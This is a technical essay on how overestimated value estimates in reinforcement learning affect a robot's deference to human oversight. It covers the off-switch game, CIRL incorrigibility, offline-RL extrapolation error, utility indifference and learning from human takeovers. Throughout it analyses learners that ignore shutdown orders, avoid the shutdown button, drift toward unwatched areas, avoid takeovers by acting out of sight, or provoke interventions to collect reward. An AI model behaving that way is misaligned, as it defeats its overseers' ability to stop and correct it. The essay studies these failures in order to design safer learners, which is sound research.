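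The optimizer's curse persists even when one option is clearly best. In a 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler revised their simulation of three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation of the noise apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the estimate for the chosen option is too high by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the corrected average is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

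When the options are equally good, the excess grows with their number. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about 0.85 standard deviations for three options and about 2 for thirty. For ten, the figure is 1.54. The table shows how this affects deference if every option is truly worth 0, the same as being switched off. The limits are calculated at the average excess, assuming that the robot's belief is centred on its highest estimate and has the same spread σ as the noise.

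| Options compared | Average excess | Tolerated fixed error rate | Tolerated noise in the human's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | Any amount |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 10% | 1.0σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.7% | 0.59σ |
| 30 | 2.04σ | 0.4% | 0.46σ |

A robot that compares ten worthless plans would therefore not consult a human who is wrong 2% of the time, even though asking her carries no penalty.

Overestimation is worst for options with uncertain estimates. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the explainer site Arbital, describes five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard error of $2, and five worth −$20 each, whose estimates have a standard error of $100. A decision-maker who picks the highest estimate will choose one of the −$20 actions about 90% of the time.

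### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing. Suppose true values are normally distributed around m with standard deviation τ, and an estimate V has noise with standard deviation σ. The corrected value is

m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls estimates towards the prior mean, and it pulls noisier estimates further. When all the estimates are equally noisy, their order stays the same. But being switched off is still worth 0, so the robot may now ask the human about an action it would otherwise have taken at once.

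When ten options have true values spread around 0 as widely as the noise, the highest estimate averages 2.18σ, but the true value of that option averages 1.09σ. Here w is one half, so shrinkage gives exactly the right average and raises the tolerated error rate from 0.2% to 1.7%.

It doesn't rise further because a search through ten options that really differ tends to find a good one. Even a perfectly calibrated robot would still bypass a human who errs 5% of the time. Shrinkage removes only the reluctance to defer that comes from estimation error, so a robot with a good plan remains reluctant. If the options' true values hardly differ, τ is small and the limit returns towards 50%.

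Shrinkage works in practice where there are data to set the prior. Companies that test many product changes and launch the apparent winners tend to overstate the winners' effects. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) estimated the prior from data and adjusted the correction to each experiment. This reduced the bias more than existing methods did, both in simulations and in evaluations at Meta. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. A robot deciding whether to ask needs an accurate value for the option it proposes, as well as a correct ranking of the options.

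Another remedy needs no prior. As in Double Q-learning, the robot can value its chosen option with a second, independent set of estimates.

### Calibrated beliefs and trained critics

Whether overestimation threatens deference depends on the kind of robot. *How to Beat It* presents the Bayesian correction as a fairly straightforward solution, and it is one for an ideal reasoner. If the robot's prior and its model of the noise are right, its expectations are right on average for whatever it proposes, so no systematic overestimate distorts its choice.

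Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) argues that calibration, rather than being Bayesian, is what prevents predictable disappointment. Estimates are calibrated if nobody could improve them by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. Bayesian methods guarantee this only under strong assumptions, typically that one of the hypotheses they consider is true. Calibration also takes experience, so it offers little protection for extreme values that the learner has rarely met. *AISC team report*, on the same problem, adds that good priors are hard to specify and that the ideal belief may require too much computation.

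Learners trained by bootstrapping fail Demski's test. For example, van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's value estimates with true values on a handful of Atari games and found the estimates consistently too high, so lowering them would have made them more accurate. DQN's training targets include no prior that would lower the estimates.

An ordinary critic also gives a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, which in the off-switch game corresponds to a robot that is certain of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking is optimal for such a robot only if the human is rational. If the estimate is positive and the human has any chance of wrongly vetoing the action, the robot acts without asking, even when the estimate is accurate. Overestimation adds the cases where a veto would have helped, in which the estimate is positive but the true value is negative.

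In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain than that increased its incentive to defer to the human but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

A reinforcement learner could also learn when to ask without representing its uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case, but in its model the incentive to defer comes from the rewards the AI learns from. An AI that learns this way by estimating values would have one estimate for acting and one for asking. The relevant error would be the difference between the errors in these two estimates, as it is for continuing and stopping.

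### Errors outside the robot's doubt

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) defend robots that sometimes disobey. Their robot infers what the human values from the human's orders, then does what seems best. If the human is imperfect and the robot's model is right, this gets better results than always obeying.

A simulated robot whose model lacked some of the features the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more, and still did better than a blindly obedient one. A missing feature is like an overestimated value in that the robot's uncertainty doesn't account for the error.

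Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for the robot to test its model of human preferences. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences it infers from that order alone would lead it to comply. If the model is sound, they nearly always should. If they often fail to, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the results of the others. A learner with inflated value estimates could likewise compare its judgement with human orders before relying on that judgement.

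*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how badly deference can fail. In CIRL, a robot learns a human's goals while helping her. In one of the paper's games, the robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the risky path at 2 or 54 instead. The robot then prefers the risky path whatever it learns about her preferences, so it ignores an order to shut down. The 5% of all cases that end in −50 make the average result negative.

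The fault here is a misspecified reward rather than overestimation, but it reduces deference in the same way. The robot gives no weight to the possibility that the action is bad, so L is 0 and a human with any chance of error is not worth asking. Carey also found a gap in Milli and colleagues' test. If the robot's model treats a better and a worse action as the same, the robot will predict the human's orders perfectly and then carry out the worse action.

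When Carey hard-coded the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human could earn 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot avoided the place where the button worked if it could. He concluded that designers need a small, verified shutdown module that the robot has no incentive to remove, even if its values are badly wrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as one over whether a value-learning robot's freedom to disobey is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug, as Carey holds.

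Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. An AI that searches hard for actions with a high score will tend to find those whose score most exceeds their true worth. Arbital applies this to the Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse too, since a wide enough search will also find flaws in the prior and the estimates of uncertainty.

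In the article's main example, an AI's designers define human values by a formula about human brains. At first the AI is unsure what the formula implies, so it treats a shout of "stop!" as evidence about that. Later it scans a brain and works out the answer exactly. If the formula was wrong, the AI is now certain of a wrong answer and learns nothing from the shout. In terms of the off-switch game, its belief has no spread left but is still wrong. Permanent uncertainty would not help, because if no evidence can reduce the AI's doubt, human behaviour can't either.

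The article also credits Scott Garrabrant with identifying a limit to the argument. If scores and true values are positively correlated and jointly normal, the option with the highest score is still the best choice. Its true value is expected to be lower than its score, but it is still likely to be good. The size of the problem therefore depends on how the errors are distributed, and the exact conditions are unsettled.

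*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent several objectives in strict order of priority. The agent uses the task reward only to choose among actions that rank equally on the safety objectives, so an inflated task value could not outweigh deference, however large it was. Deference would still depend on accurate values for the safety objectives, which a learner could also get wrong if it estimated them by bootstrapping.

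## Poorly explored regions and the gaps that interruption leaves

An ordinary critic gives no measure of uncertainty, even for actions the learner has never taken. A learner that follows the highest value may therefore enter an unfamiliar region because the region is good, or because nothing has yet corrected an overestimate. The cause of the overestimate matters for oversight, because only some overestimates disappear once the learner acts on them.

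### Optimism, maximization bias and missing data

Engineers often make a learner optimistic on purpose so that it tries every action a few times. They start its values high, or add a bonus to actions it has seldom taken. Suppose the warehouse yard has a loading ramp that the robot has never used. If the ramp's value starts at 12 and no other action is worth more than 10, the robot will use the ramp, learn what it is worth and adjust the value. The optimism fades with more data, as the engineers intended.

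Maximization bias, by contrast, comes from the updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues call it "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". It can persist through many thousands of tries, as it did for the roulette player. This bias draws a learner to places with many similar options and noisy outcomes, even ones it has visited often. Van Hasselt treats optimism and overestimation as independent. For example, an engineer can start Double Q-learning with high values and get the extra exploration without the lasting bias.

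A learner's value estimates can also be wrong because of the data it trains on. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error and trace it to several causes. The data may contain nothing close to an action, so the network has to estimate the action's value from other actions. They may contain too few outcomes to show how likely each one is. Even when the data are sufficient, training gives most weight to common actions, so the network may fit rare ones badly.

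Extrapolation error can make an estimate too high or too low, but a learner that picks the highest estimate mostly picks ones that are too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and give random rewards with a standard deviation of 1. The learner has tried nine of them 100 times each and the tenth only once. The tenth action then has the highest average reward about 44% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten had been tried equally often. When it does, its estimate is too high by about 0.9 on average. The rest of the time, another action has the highest average, so a learner that always takes the highest estimate doesn't choose the tenth.

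### When the pull towards noisy regions helps

The two-state problem that Lan and colleagues used to compare correction methods also shows when overestimation helps a learner explore. They adapted it from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. The learner either stops at once for a reward of 0 or continues to a choice of eight actions with noisy rewards that average +0.1 or −0.1.

The learners stored their values in tables, started them at random numbers near zero, and used a step size of 0.01. They acted at random 10% of the time, so the best possible learner would continue in 95% of episodes when the average reward was +0.1 and in 5% when it was −0.1. Lan and colleagues measured how far each method was from these targets, averaged over 5,000 runs.

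As described earlier, Q-learning did best at +0.1, where Double Q-learning wrongly settled on stopping, and Double Q-learning was fastest at −0.1. Maxmin Q-learning made progress at +0.1 with every number of estimates tested, from two to eight. At −0.1, the Maxmin versions with the most estimates were the next fastest after Double Q-learning.

A rough calculation suggests why overestimation only delayed Q-learning at −0.1. With this step size, random rewards alone would give each of the eight estimates a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the highest would average about 0.06 above the true value. Continuing would then appear to be worth about −0.04, which is still less than stopping. If the true average had been −0.03, the same bias would have made continuing look better indefinitely. (The calculation assumes that the learner updates all eight actions equally often and uses each reward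 once. The actual learners reused recent experience and favoured some actions, which would change the size of the bias.)

The example also shows how much harder it is to unlearn a wrong decision to stop. A learner that undervalues the noisy region enters it in only 5% of episodes, so it gathers evidence there 19 times more slowly than a learner that overvalues it. Lan and colleagues expect overestimation to help when the noisiest regions are also the most valuable, and to cause over-exploration when those regions have low value. But noisy rewards are not generally a sign of high rewards, so whether the bias helps depends largely on luck.

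In another of their experiments, the bias appears to have done more than delay learning. A car has to climb out of a valley, and it loses an average of 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. When Lan and colleagues made the rewards extremely noisy, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps after 1,000 training episodes. Maxmin Q-learning was much more stable.

### What trying an action can correct

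A learner that keeps acting tends to correct its overestimates, because it chooses overvalued actions and finds that they disappoint. Suppose the ramp ends the day's work with a reward of 3, but the robot's network values it at 15. With a step size of 0.1, each use moves the estimate a tenth of the way to 3. After six uses it is below 10, the value of carrying boxes, and the robot goes back to carrying. The correction costs 7 in lost reward each time, or 42 in total. (The figures are illustrative and assume that the estimate for carrying stays at 10.)

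Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error can help a learner that gathers its own data, because overestimated values lead it to explore regions where it has the least data. Van Hasselt makes a similar point about his grid experiment, where the learners mostly took the action with the highest estimate. They therefore took overestimated actions unusually often, which can reduce the overestimation.

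Lee, Hu and He (2021) argue in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* that a learner explores worse when it mostly follows its highest estimates, because it favours the actions with the largest maximization bias. This slows convergence. They expect the problem to be greatest when some states offer many more actions than others, because the highest of many estimates is more inflated than the highest of a few.

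These views are compatible, because trying an action reveals its immediate reward but not necessarily its future value. The ramp's estimate falls quickly because the ramp ends the episode, so its target contains only the reward. If the ramp led to another yard with inflated values, each use would move the ramp's estimate towards an inflated target. To correct the estimate, the robot would have to try the actions in the second yard too, and maximization bias there might persist after many tries.

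Lee and colleagues also prove that Q-learning doesn't correct itself when a fixed rule chooses its actions. If its starting errors average zero, its values stay, on average, at or above the true values throughout training. A learner that chooses its own actions can do better, but only for the actions it takes.

In *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, Waltz and Okhrin (2022) suggest that this connection with exploration may explain why biased estimates don't always harm learning. They cite other researchers who want to separate the two problems by first making the estimates unbiased and then improving exploration. Their method replaces the highest estimate with the average estimate for all actions that a statistical test can't show to be worse than the apparent best. The stricter the test, the lower the resulting estimate. In one version, the learner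 sometimes follows its highest estimates without exploring, compares the rewards with its predictions and adjusts the test accordingly.

The separation has a practical advantage for oversight because an engineer who wants a robot to explore can decide where to add a bonus and leave it out of dangerous areas. The engineer has no such control over maximization bias or extrapolation error.

### Learning without being able to try

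In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, a learner trains on a fixed set of recorded experience and can't collect more. Engineers use it when trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. Q-learning suits this setting in principle because it can learn from behaviour other than its own, but it can't try the actions it overvalues and correct its estimates from the results.

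Fujimoto and colleagues tested this by training DDPG, the actor-critic method described earlier, on three sets of data from the one-legged Hopper robot:

- everything that another DDPG learner experienced in a million steps with a lot of random exploration
- the experience of another DDPG learner that was training at the same time
- a million steps recorded from an already trained learner

The offline learner did much worse than the learner that supplied the data in all three cases, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The comparison with a learner training at the same time is the most informative, because both used the same algorithm and the same data. The only important difference was that the other learner chose the actions, yet it did far better in every trial. When the data came from a trained learner, the offline learner had only good behaviour to learn from,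 but it soon began to prefer other actions, and nothing in the data could correct its value estimates for them.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) reports much the same result for a different actor-critic method, SAC, on the simulated robot HalfCheetah. SAC trained on expert data earned negative returns while its value estimates became enormous, and adding more expert data did not solve the problem.

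They attribute this to bootstrapping, which compounds errors. Training reduces fitting error only for actions in the data. If the targets use the values of other actions, errors in those values enter the targets and spread back to familiar states.

Offline learners can also fail without large overestimates. A later study, *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), paired active learners with passive ones that trained on the active learners' data. Across 57 Atari games, the passive learners generally failed to learn properly, but only about 12 games showed strong overestimation that kept growing. The active and passive learners gave similar values to the actions the active learner usually took, but agreed less about the others. After 100 million steps, their preferred actions differed in more than three quarters of states on average.

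#### Staying close to the data

One remedy is to restrict which actions the learner may consider. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). A second network learns to suggest actions similar to those in the data, and the learner adjusts these slightly and picks the best. Kumar and colleagues argued that staying so close to the recorded behaviour is too restrictive when that behaviour is poor. Their method, BEAR, allows any action that appears reasonably often in the data, without requiring the learner to choose actions in the same proportions.

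Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid where the recorded behaviour mostly leads to the wrong corner. Unrestricted Q-learning spreads large errors from rarely visited squares to well-visited ones. Learning only the value of the recorded behaviour avoids most of this error, but the learner then heads for the wrong corner. Taking the maximum only over actions with enough data gives the best results.

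Another remedy is to lower the values themselves. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced CQL, which adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

α × (average value of the actions the learner would choose − average value of the actions in the data)

Minimizing this penalty lowers the estimated values of actions that the policy would tend to choose but that are missing from the data, and raises the values of recorded actions. A larger α strengthens both effects. Under certain conditions, the learned value of the policy is then a lower bound on its true value. The method also widens the gap in value between recorded and unrecorded actions. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the learner therefore tends to choose recorded actions.

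The table compares CQL with SAC and with behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions. The scores, taken from the CQL paper, are averages over four runs, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

| Robot and data | SAC | Behavioural cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random behaviour | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| HalfCheetah, expert behaviour | −1.9 | 107.0 | 104.8 |
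| HalfCheetah, both | 53.0 | 1.3 | 92.5 |
| Hopper, expert behaviour | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, both | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |

On HalfCheetah, SAC learned more from random behaviour than from an expert's, and most from the two combined. Random behaviour includes many bad actions, so SAC can learn that they are bad. Expert data contains almost none, so SAC has to estimate their values without evidence. But varied data isn't always enough. SAC scored below 12 on Hopper and Walker2d with every kind of data in the comparison.

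These remedies have drawbacks. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single policy, even methods designed for fixed data did no better than that policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes that methods like CQL tend to underestimate values too much. A learner this cautious avoids unfamiliar regions whether they are good or bad.

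### Actions that a supervisor always blocks

A supervisor can create the same kind of gap in a learner that is still collecting data. If a human always stops the robot from using the ramp, the robot never learns what the ramp is worth. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when Q-learning uses a fixed set of data and stores its values in a table, the value of an action missing from the data never changes from its starting point. The same applies to an action that a supervisor always blocks. In a neural network, training on other actions may also change the blocked action's value.

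A blocked action can do harm even if it is never carried out, because Q-learning can still use its value in the targets for other actions. Suppose the ramp has a value of 15, and whenever the robot tries to use it, a human sends the robot inside instead. The software correctly credits the result to coming inside, so the ramp's value stays at 15. Going out then has a target of 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 instead of 9, and carrying a box has a target of 1 + 13.5 = 14.5. The robot goes out, heads for the ramp, is sent inside and goes out again. It earns nothing, although carrying boxes would be worth 10. This happens whenever the ramp's value is above 10.

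Ordinary Sarsa behaves differently with the same error. Its target for going out uses the value of the action the human imposes, so the ramp's value doesn't inflate it. But once outside, the robot still heads for the ramp and gets sent in. With little exploration, it therefore learns that going out is worth only about 4.9 and sorting boxes is worth 6, and it stays inside. One untested value thus draws the Q-learning robot to its supervisor and keeps the Sarsa robot away. (Both outcomes are calculations for the invented warehouse.)

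The gap is one reason why Orseau and Armstrong require the learner to ignore some interruptions. In one of the schedules they prove sufficient, the learner acts at random with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and ignores an interruption with the same probability. Suppose there are four actions, the operator tries to interrupt on every visit, and the interruption never imposes the blocked action itself. The chance that the learner takes this action on visit n is then:

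- 1/√n − 3/(4n) if the action has the highest estimate
- 1/(4n) if it doesn't

Over a million visits, these add up to about 1,988 tries if the action always has the highest estimate, and about 3.6 if it never does. (The totals are calculated from the schedule and don't appear in Orseau and Armstrong's paper.)

The schedule therefore corrects overestimates quickly and underestimates extremely slowly. The overvalued ramp would lose its appeal after six tries, which would take about 27 visits to the yard. An undervalued action would need about 10^17 visits to get ten tries. The convergence theorem still holds, because both totals grow without limit, but it gives no estimate of how long a learner will remain wrong about an action its supervisor dislikes.

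If using the ramp could injure someone, even six tries are too many. The supervisor should block it every time, and the designers need another way to deal with its value. They could let the robot try the ramp in a simulator, or leave untried actions out of the maximum, as the table-based version of BCQ does. Going out would then have its correct value of 9, and the robot would carry boxes.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a world without randomness, a learner restricted to the actions in its data does at least as well as the behaviour that produced the data, starting from any state the data contain. If a robot and its supervisor produced the data together, the learner should therefore at least match their combined performance. However, it would never find out that a blocked action was good.

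### Giving rejected actions a low value

Some methods treat a human's intervention as evidence about the action it replaced. In PVP (Peng et al., 2023), the learner receives no reward. It uses human interventions to assign values to actions, then spreads these values to earlier states by bootstrapping. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng et al., 2024) describes a driving system that builds on this idea.

In HAIM-DRL, a human sits at the wheel of a simulated car and takes over when the learner is about to do something dangerous. The software records both the action the learner proposed and the one the human took. For each takeover, training then reduces

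value of the learner's action − value of the human's action

HAIM-DRL lowers the value of the action the human rejected and raises the value of the action the human took instead. The idea comes from CQL, which lowers values because data are missing rather than because a human objected. In the warehouse, HAIM-DRL would teach the robot to prefer coming inside to using the ramp, even though the robot had never used the ramp.

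The learner trained for 30,000 steps, or about 65 minutes, and the human was in control for about a quarter of the steps. The car reached its destination in 85% of test drives and had about 30 safety violations during training. A version of SAC with a hand-designed reward succeeded in 83% of drives, but needed a million steps and had about 2,800 violations. CQL, trained on a fixed set of 49,000 steps, succeeded in only 13%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of lowering the values of rejected actions, since the methods also differ in how they collect data and what they optimize.

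The results also depend on the human. Huang and colleagues used one driver with seven years' experience, and they assume the human rarely acts unsafely after taking over and rarely fails to take over when the learner acts unsafely. Neither assumption limits how often the human steps in needlessly. If a nervous supervisor blocks a good action, its estimated value falls, and there is no reward to correct the mistake. A network may also spread the low value to similar situations, so a robot stopped from using the ramp in the rain may avoid it on dry days too.

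Huang and colleagues also treat the absence of a takeover as approval. This is reasonable when an attentive driver can see the whole road, but much less so when the driver is tired or distracted, because the learner then gets the same signal for a dangerous action as for a safe one.

HAIM-DRL also gives the learner a reason to avoid takeovers. Huang and colleagues found this necessary because the learner might otherwise come to rely on the human, for example by repeatedly drifting towards the edge of the road because the human always steers it back. They add a penalty at the start of each takeover, which is larger the more the learner's action differs from the human's. A separate value function predicts the total future penalty, and the learner tries to keep it low. The learner can do this by driving well, but it could also do it by driving where the human can't see.

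### Less data or less oversight?

Extrapolation error is most likely to draw a learner into unfamiliar regions when the learner can't collect the data that would correct the error. But the error depends on what the data contain, not on whether anyone is watching. Suppose a robot has never entered any of ten rooms, and its value estimates for them have independent errors of the same typical size. If five of the rooms have cameras, the room with the highest estimate will have no camera half the time. If only one has a camera, that rises to 90% of the time. The error draws the robot just as strongly in both cases, and only the placement of the cameras determines whether the robot ends up unobserved.

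The data can have a gap even in the most closely supervised place. The Q-learning robot had never tried the ramp because a human always stood in the way, and it overestimated the ramp's value, so it went straight to that human.

Overestimation pulls the robot away from oversight only if the regions with little data are also the ones with little supervision. This can happen when engineers take the sensible precaution of training the robot only where someone can watch it. All its experience then comes from supervised areas, so when they later give it access to the whole site, its least reliable values are for places where nobody will stop it. If it overvalues one of these places by more than the true advantage of its best familiar option, it will go there. It may then discover its mistake, but nobody will be present to limit the damage.

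Interventions can also create the link if they lower the learner's values, as a takeover cost does and as ending the episode did in the watched corridor. The robot then has a reason to prefer unwatched areas, even where it has plenty of data.

Cautious methods such as CQL would make the robot less inclined to enter unwatched, unfamiliar rooms. They would also keep it out of unfamiliar rooms with cameras, which are the safest places for it to learn. A bonus for exploring rooms with cameras could offset this, if the robot were allowed to collect new data there.

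The experiments on extrapolation error by Fujimoto, Kumar and their colleagues had no supervisor, so they can't show whether learners drift away from oversight. A test would need to vary data and supervision separately, with watched and unwatched rooms among both the familiar and the unfamiliar ones. If all the rooms were equally valuable and interventions didn't affect the learner's values, a preference for unfamiliar rooms, watched or not, would point to extrapolation error, while a preference for unwatched rooms, familiar or not, would need another explanation.

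## Learning from human interventions with inflated values

Overestimation can also make a learner seek intervention, because inflated estimates can make an interruption look better than it is. This can happen when designers reward a learner for accepting interruptions, or when training credits the learner with the results of human help.

### Paying a learner to accept interruption

An agent has a reason to resist or cause its own shutdown, depending on whether it values running or being shut down more. Arbital's *Utility indifference* gives the example of an AI that builds a robotic arm to press its own shutdown button. In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference as a remedy, which adjusts the agent's rewards so that it values both outcomes equally.

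Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, express this adjustment as a payment that the agent receives just after the change:

W(old policy, old reward) − W(new policy, new reward)

Here W is the agent's own estimate of the reward still to come. The compensatory reward therefore equals the amount the agent estimates it would lose by being interrupted. For a permanent shutdown with a value of zero, this amount is the agent's entire estimated continuation value.

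Their example is a robot at a concert venue that first gives wristbands to people who seem old enough to drink, then works at the bar and serves anyone with a wristband. If it gets rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks later. The reward adjustment at the changeover subtracts the reward it expects from the bar, so it gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands and gives them only to people who look old enough.

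The method has known flaws even when the value estimates are correct. Because the compensating reward subtracts the value the agent expects after the change, an agent can ruin its later performance and lose nothing overall. Arbital concludes that an agent able to modify itself would not keep its shutdown function.

#### When the payment rests on an inflated estimate

The papers on indifference barely address estimation error. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, proves that the agent gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change, but the proof uses exact expected values. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of its world. If the agent's model is wrong, they advise designers to still use it to calculate the compensatory reward. This keeps the reward consistent with the agent's decisions, but it doesn't deal with an agent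 that later learns from the rewards it actually collects.

Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to a robot, but the robot estimates it at 12. The operator therefore gives it a reward of 12 for shutting down, which makes it indifferent between the two. If it happens to continue, it receives 10. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate for continuing falls to 11.8 while its estimate for shutdown stays at 12, so it now prefers shutdown.

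Recalculating the payment doesn't remove this preference. The next shutdown pays 11.8, which lowers the robot's value for shutdown to 11.98. Further shutdowns bring it closer to 11.8 but never below, so a robot that always takes the higher value will choose shutdown every time. Only a random decision to continue can lower the other estimate further, and each one renews the preference. It disappears only when the estimate for continuing reaches 10. (This example is illustrative. It assumes that the robot learns from the full reward it collects after continuing, and that this is always exactly 10.)

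The robot's preference for shutdown is weak at first, since it would give up at most 0.2 in reward to reach the switch. The preference becomes stronger if engineers calculate the shutdown reward with a frozen copy of the critic. That reward then stays at 12, and as the robot learns that continuing is worth 10, the difference grows to 2 and stays there. If bootstrapping instead holds the estimate for continuing at 12, the robot remains indifferent, although it would receive 2 more by shutting down. A method that compares the total rewards of whole episodes, such as an evolution strategy, would find that advantage.

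In general, the operator overcompensates the robot by the error in the value of continuing minus the error in the value of what follows the intervention. With an override, the compensation is correct if both values are inflated by the same amount. If the value of what follows is more inflated, the compensation is too small and the robot has a reason to resist. With a permanent shutdown, nothing offsets the error in the value of continuing.

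Compensating the robot for shutdowns based on its own value estimates also rewards it for going where those estimates are most inflated. Suppose two yards are both worth 10, but the robot estimates the familiar one at 10 and the unfamiliar one at 12. It then receives 2 more reward for being shut down in the unfamiliar yard.

Experience may also do little to correct the estimate. In Armstrong's 2015 design, the signal to change goals passes through a random process that almost never blocks it, and the compensatory reward depends on what the agent would expect if the signal were blocked. A learner that relies on trial and error would have almost no data about blocked signals. Carey found that rewarding an agent with the value it expects once it has reached the button doesn't necessarily remove its incentive to avoid the button, so he suggested using the value it would expect if it avoided shutdown.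 That value also depends on a course the agent doesn't take when it shuts down.

#### Designs in which the error cancels

Q-learning needs no compensatory reward for an override, even if its estimates are inflated. Armstrong's post *indifference and compensatory rewards* points out that the two terms in that reward are equal because the estimates already ignore the override. For Sarsa, the correction is a fraction of the difference between the value of the learner's own next action and the value of the imposed one. Adding it gives the same update as Safe Sarsa.

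A more recent design, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), avoids the later disappointment too. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject updates to its goal. Its reward is the estimated value of taking that action while rejecting updates, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them. The agent receives this reward before it carries out the action, and its discount factor is zero, so later results don't count.

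If the underlying estimate is 12 instead of 10, rejecting updates is worth 12 and accepting them is worth 12 + δ. The agent prefers to accept by exactly δ, however large the error. Inflated estimates can still make it choose the wrong action for its task. (This is a deduction from the published formula, not a result the paper reports.)

### Credit for human help

A learner may seek intervention even without a reward for doing so, because a human who takes over often leaves it in a better position. Suppose a self-driving car is near the edge of the road. Steering back by itself is worth 6. If it drifts further, a human takes over and leaves it in a position worth 8. With γ at 0.9, drifting is worth 7.2, so the car drifts. If the car overestimates the value of the position after the takeover by 1, drifting appears to be worth 8.1.

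*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) warns of this behaviour. When a human shares control during training, the learned values apply to the human and the car together. They may be accurate for that pair but too high for the car alone, and a car that relies on human intervention will fail when nobody is there. The remedy is a takeover penalty like the one in HAIM-DRL. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses a similar penalty.

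### Adding a bonus to interventions

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a test of inflated values around interventions. They deliberately raised the value of human interventions to help robots learn from them, and compared a design that stops the extra value from spreading to earlier states with one that lets it spread.

#### When people step in

The researchers first studied how people intervene. Eight participants each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers then trained a separate learner for each task and used its values to judge the robot's actions and the humans' corrections.

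People tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than when it chose an especially bad action. A simple model based on stalled progress caught 61% of interventions in data it had not trained on, and 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions. A model based on the quality of the robot's latest action caught 45%, and 11% of its flags were correct.

The corrections were often poor. On average, reaching the goal took 3.2 times as long after a human's correction as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary human demonstrations. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections. These figures rely on the reference learner's value estimates, which may contain errors.

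#### One critic or two

Because the corrections were imperfect, Teegavarapu and colleagues used them to guide exploration rather than as examples to copy exactly. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus b to the reward whenever a human is in control. It trains two critics with these targets:

- Task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)
- Optimistic critic: r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The actor is trained mainly to choose actions that the optimistic critic values highly, and slightly to imitate the human's corrections. Both critics' targets take their future term from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus. The bonus b therefore raises the value of the human's action but not of the robot's action just before the takeover.

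With a single critic, the bonus would enter the future term and spread backwards. Suppose the robot stalls and a human takes over for ten steps. With γ at 0.99, the bonuses are together worth about 9.6b when the takeover begins, and about 9.5b one step earlier, when the robot takes the action that provokes it. Finishing the task gives a reward of 1. At b = 0.01, provoking the human adds about 0.1 to the value of that action, but at b = 0.5 it adds about 4.7, much more than finishing the task is worth. (The ten-step takeover is illustrative. The discount factor and the range of bonuses come from the paper.)

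Teegavarapu and colleagues tested bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 on simulated robot tasks, with a computer model in place of the human supervisor. Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable across this range, but with a single critic it fell as the bonus rose. They attribute the drop to the bonus spreading back to the states before the interventions, where it reinforces the actions that triggered the interventions.

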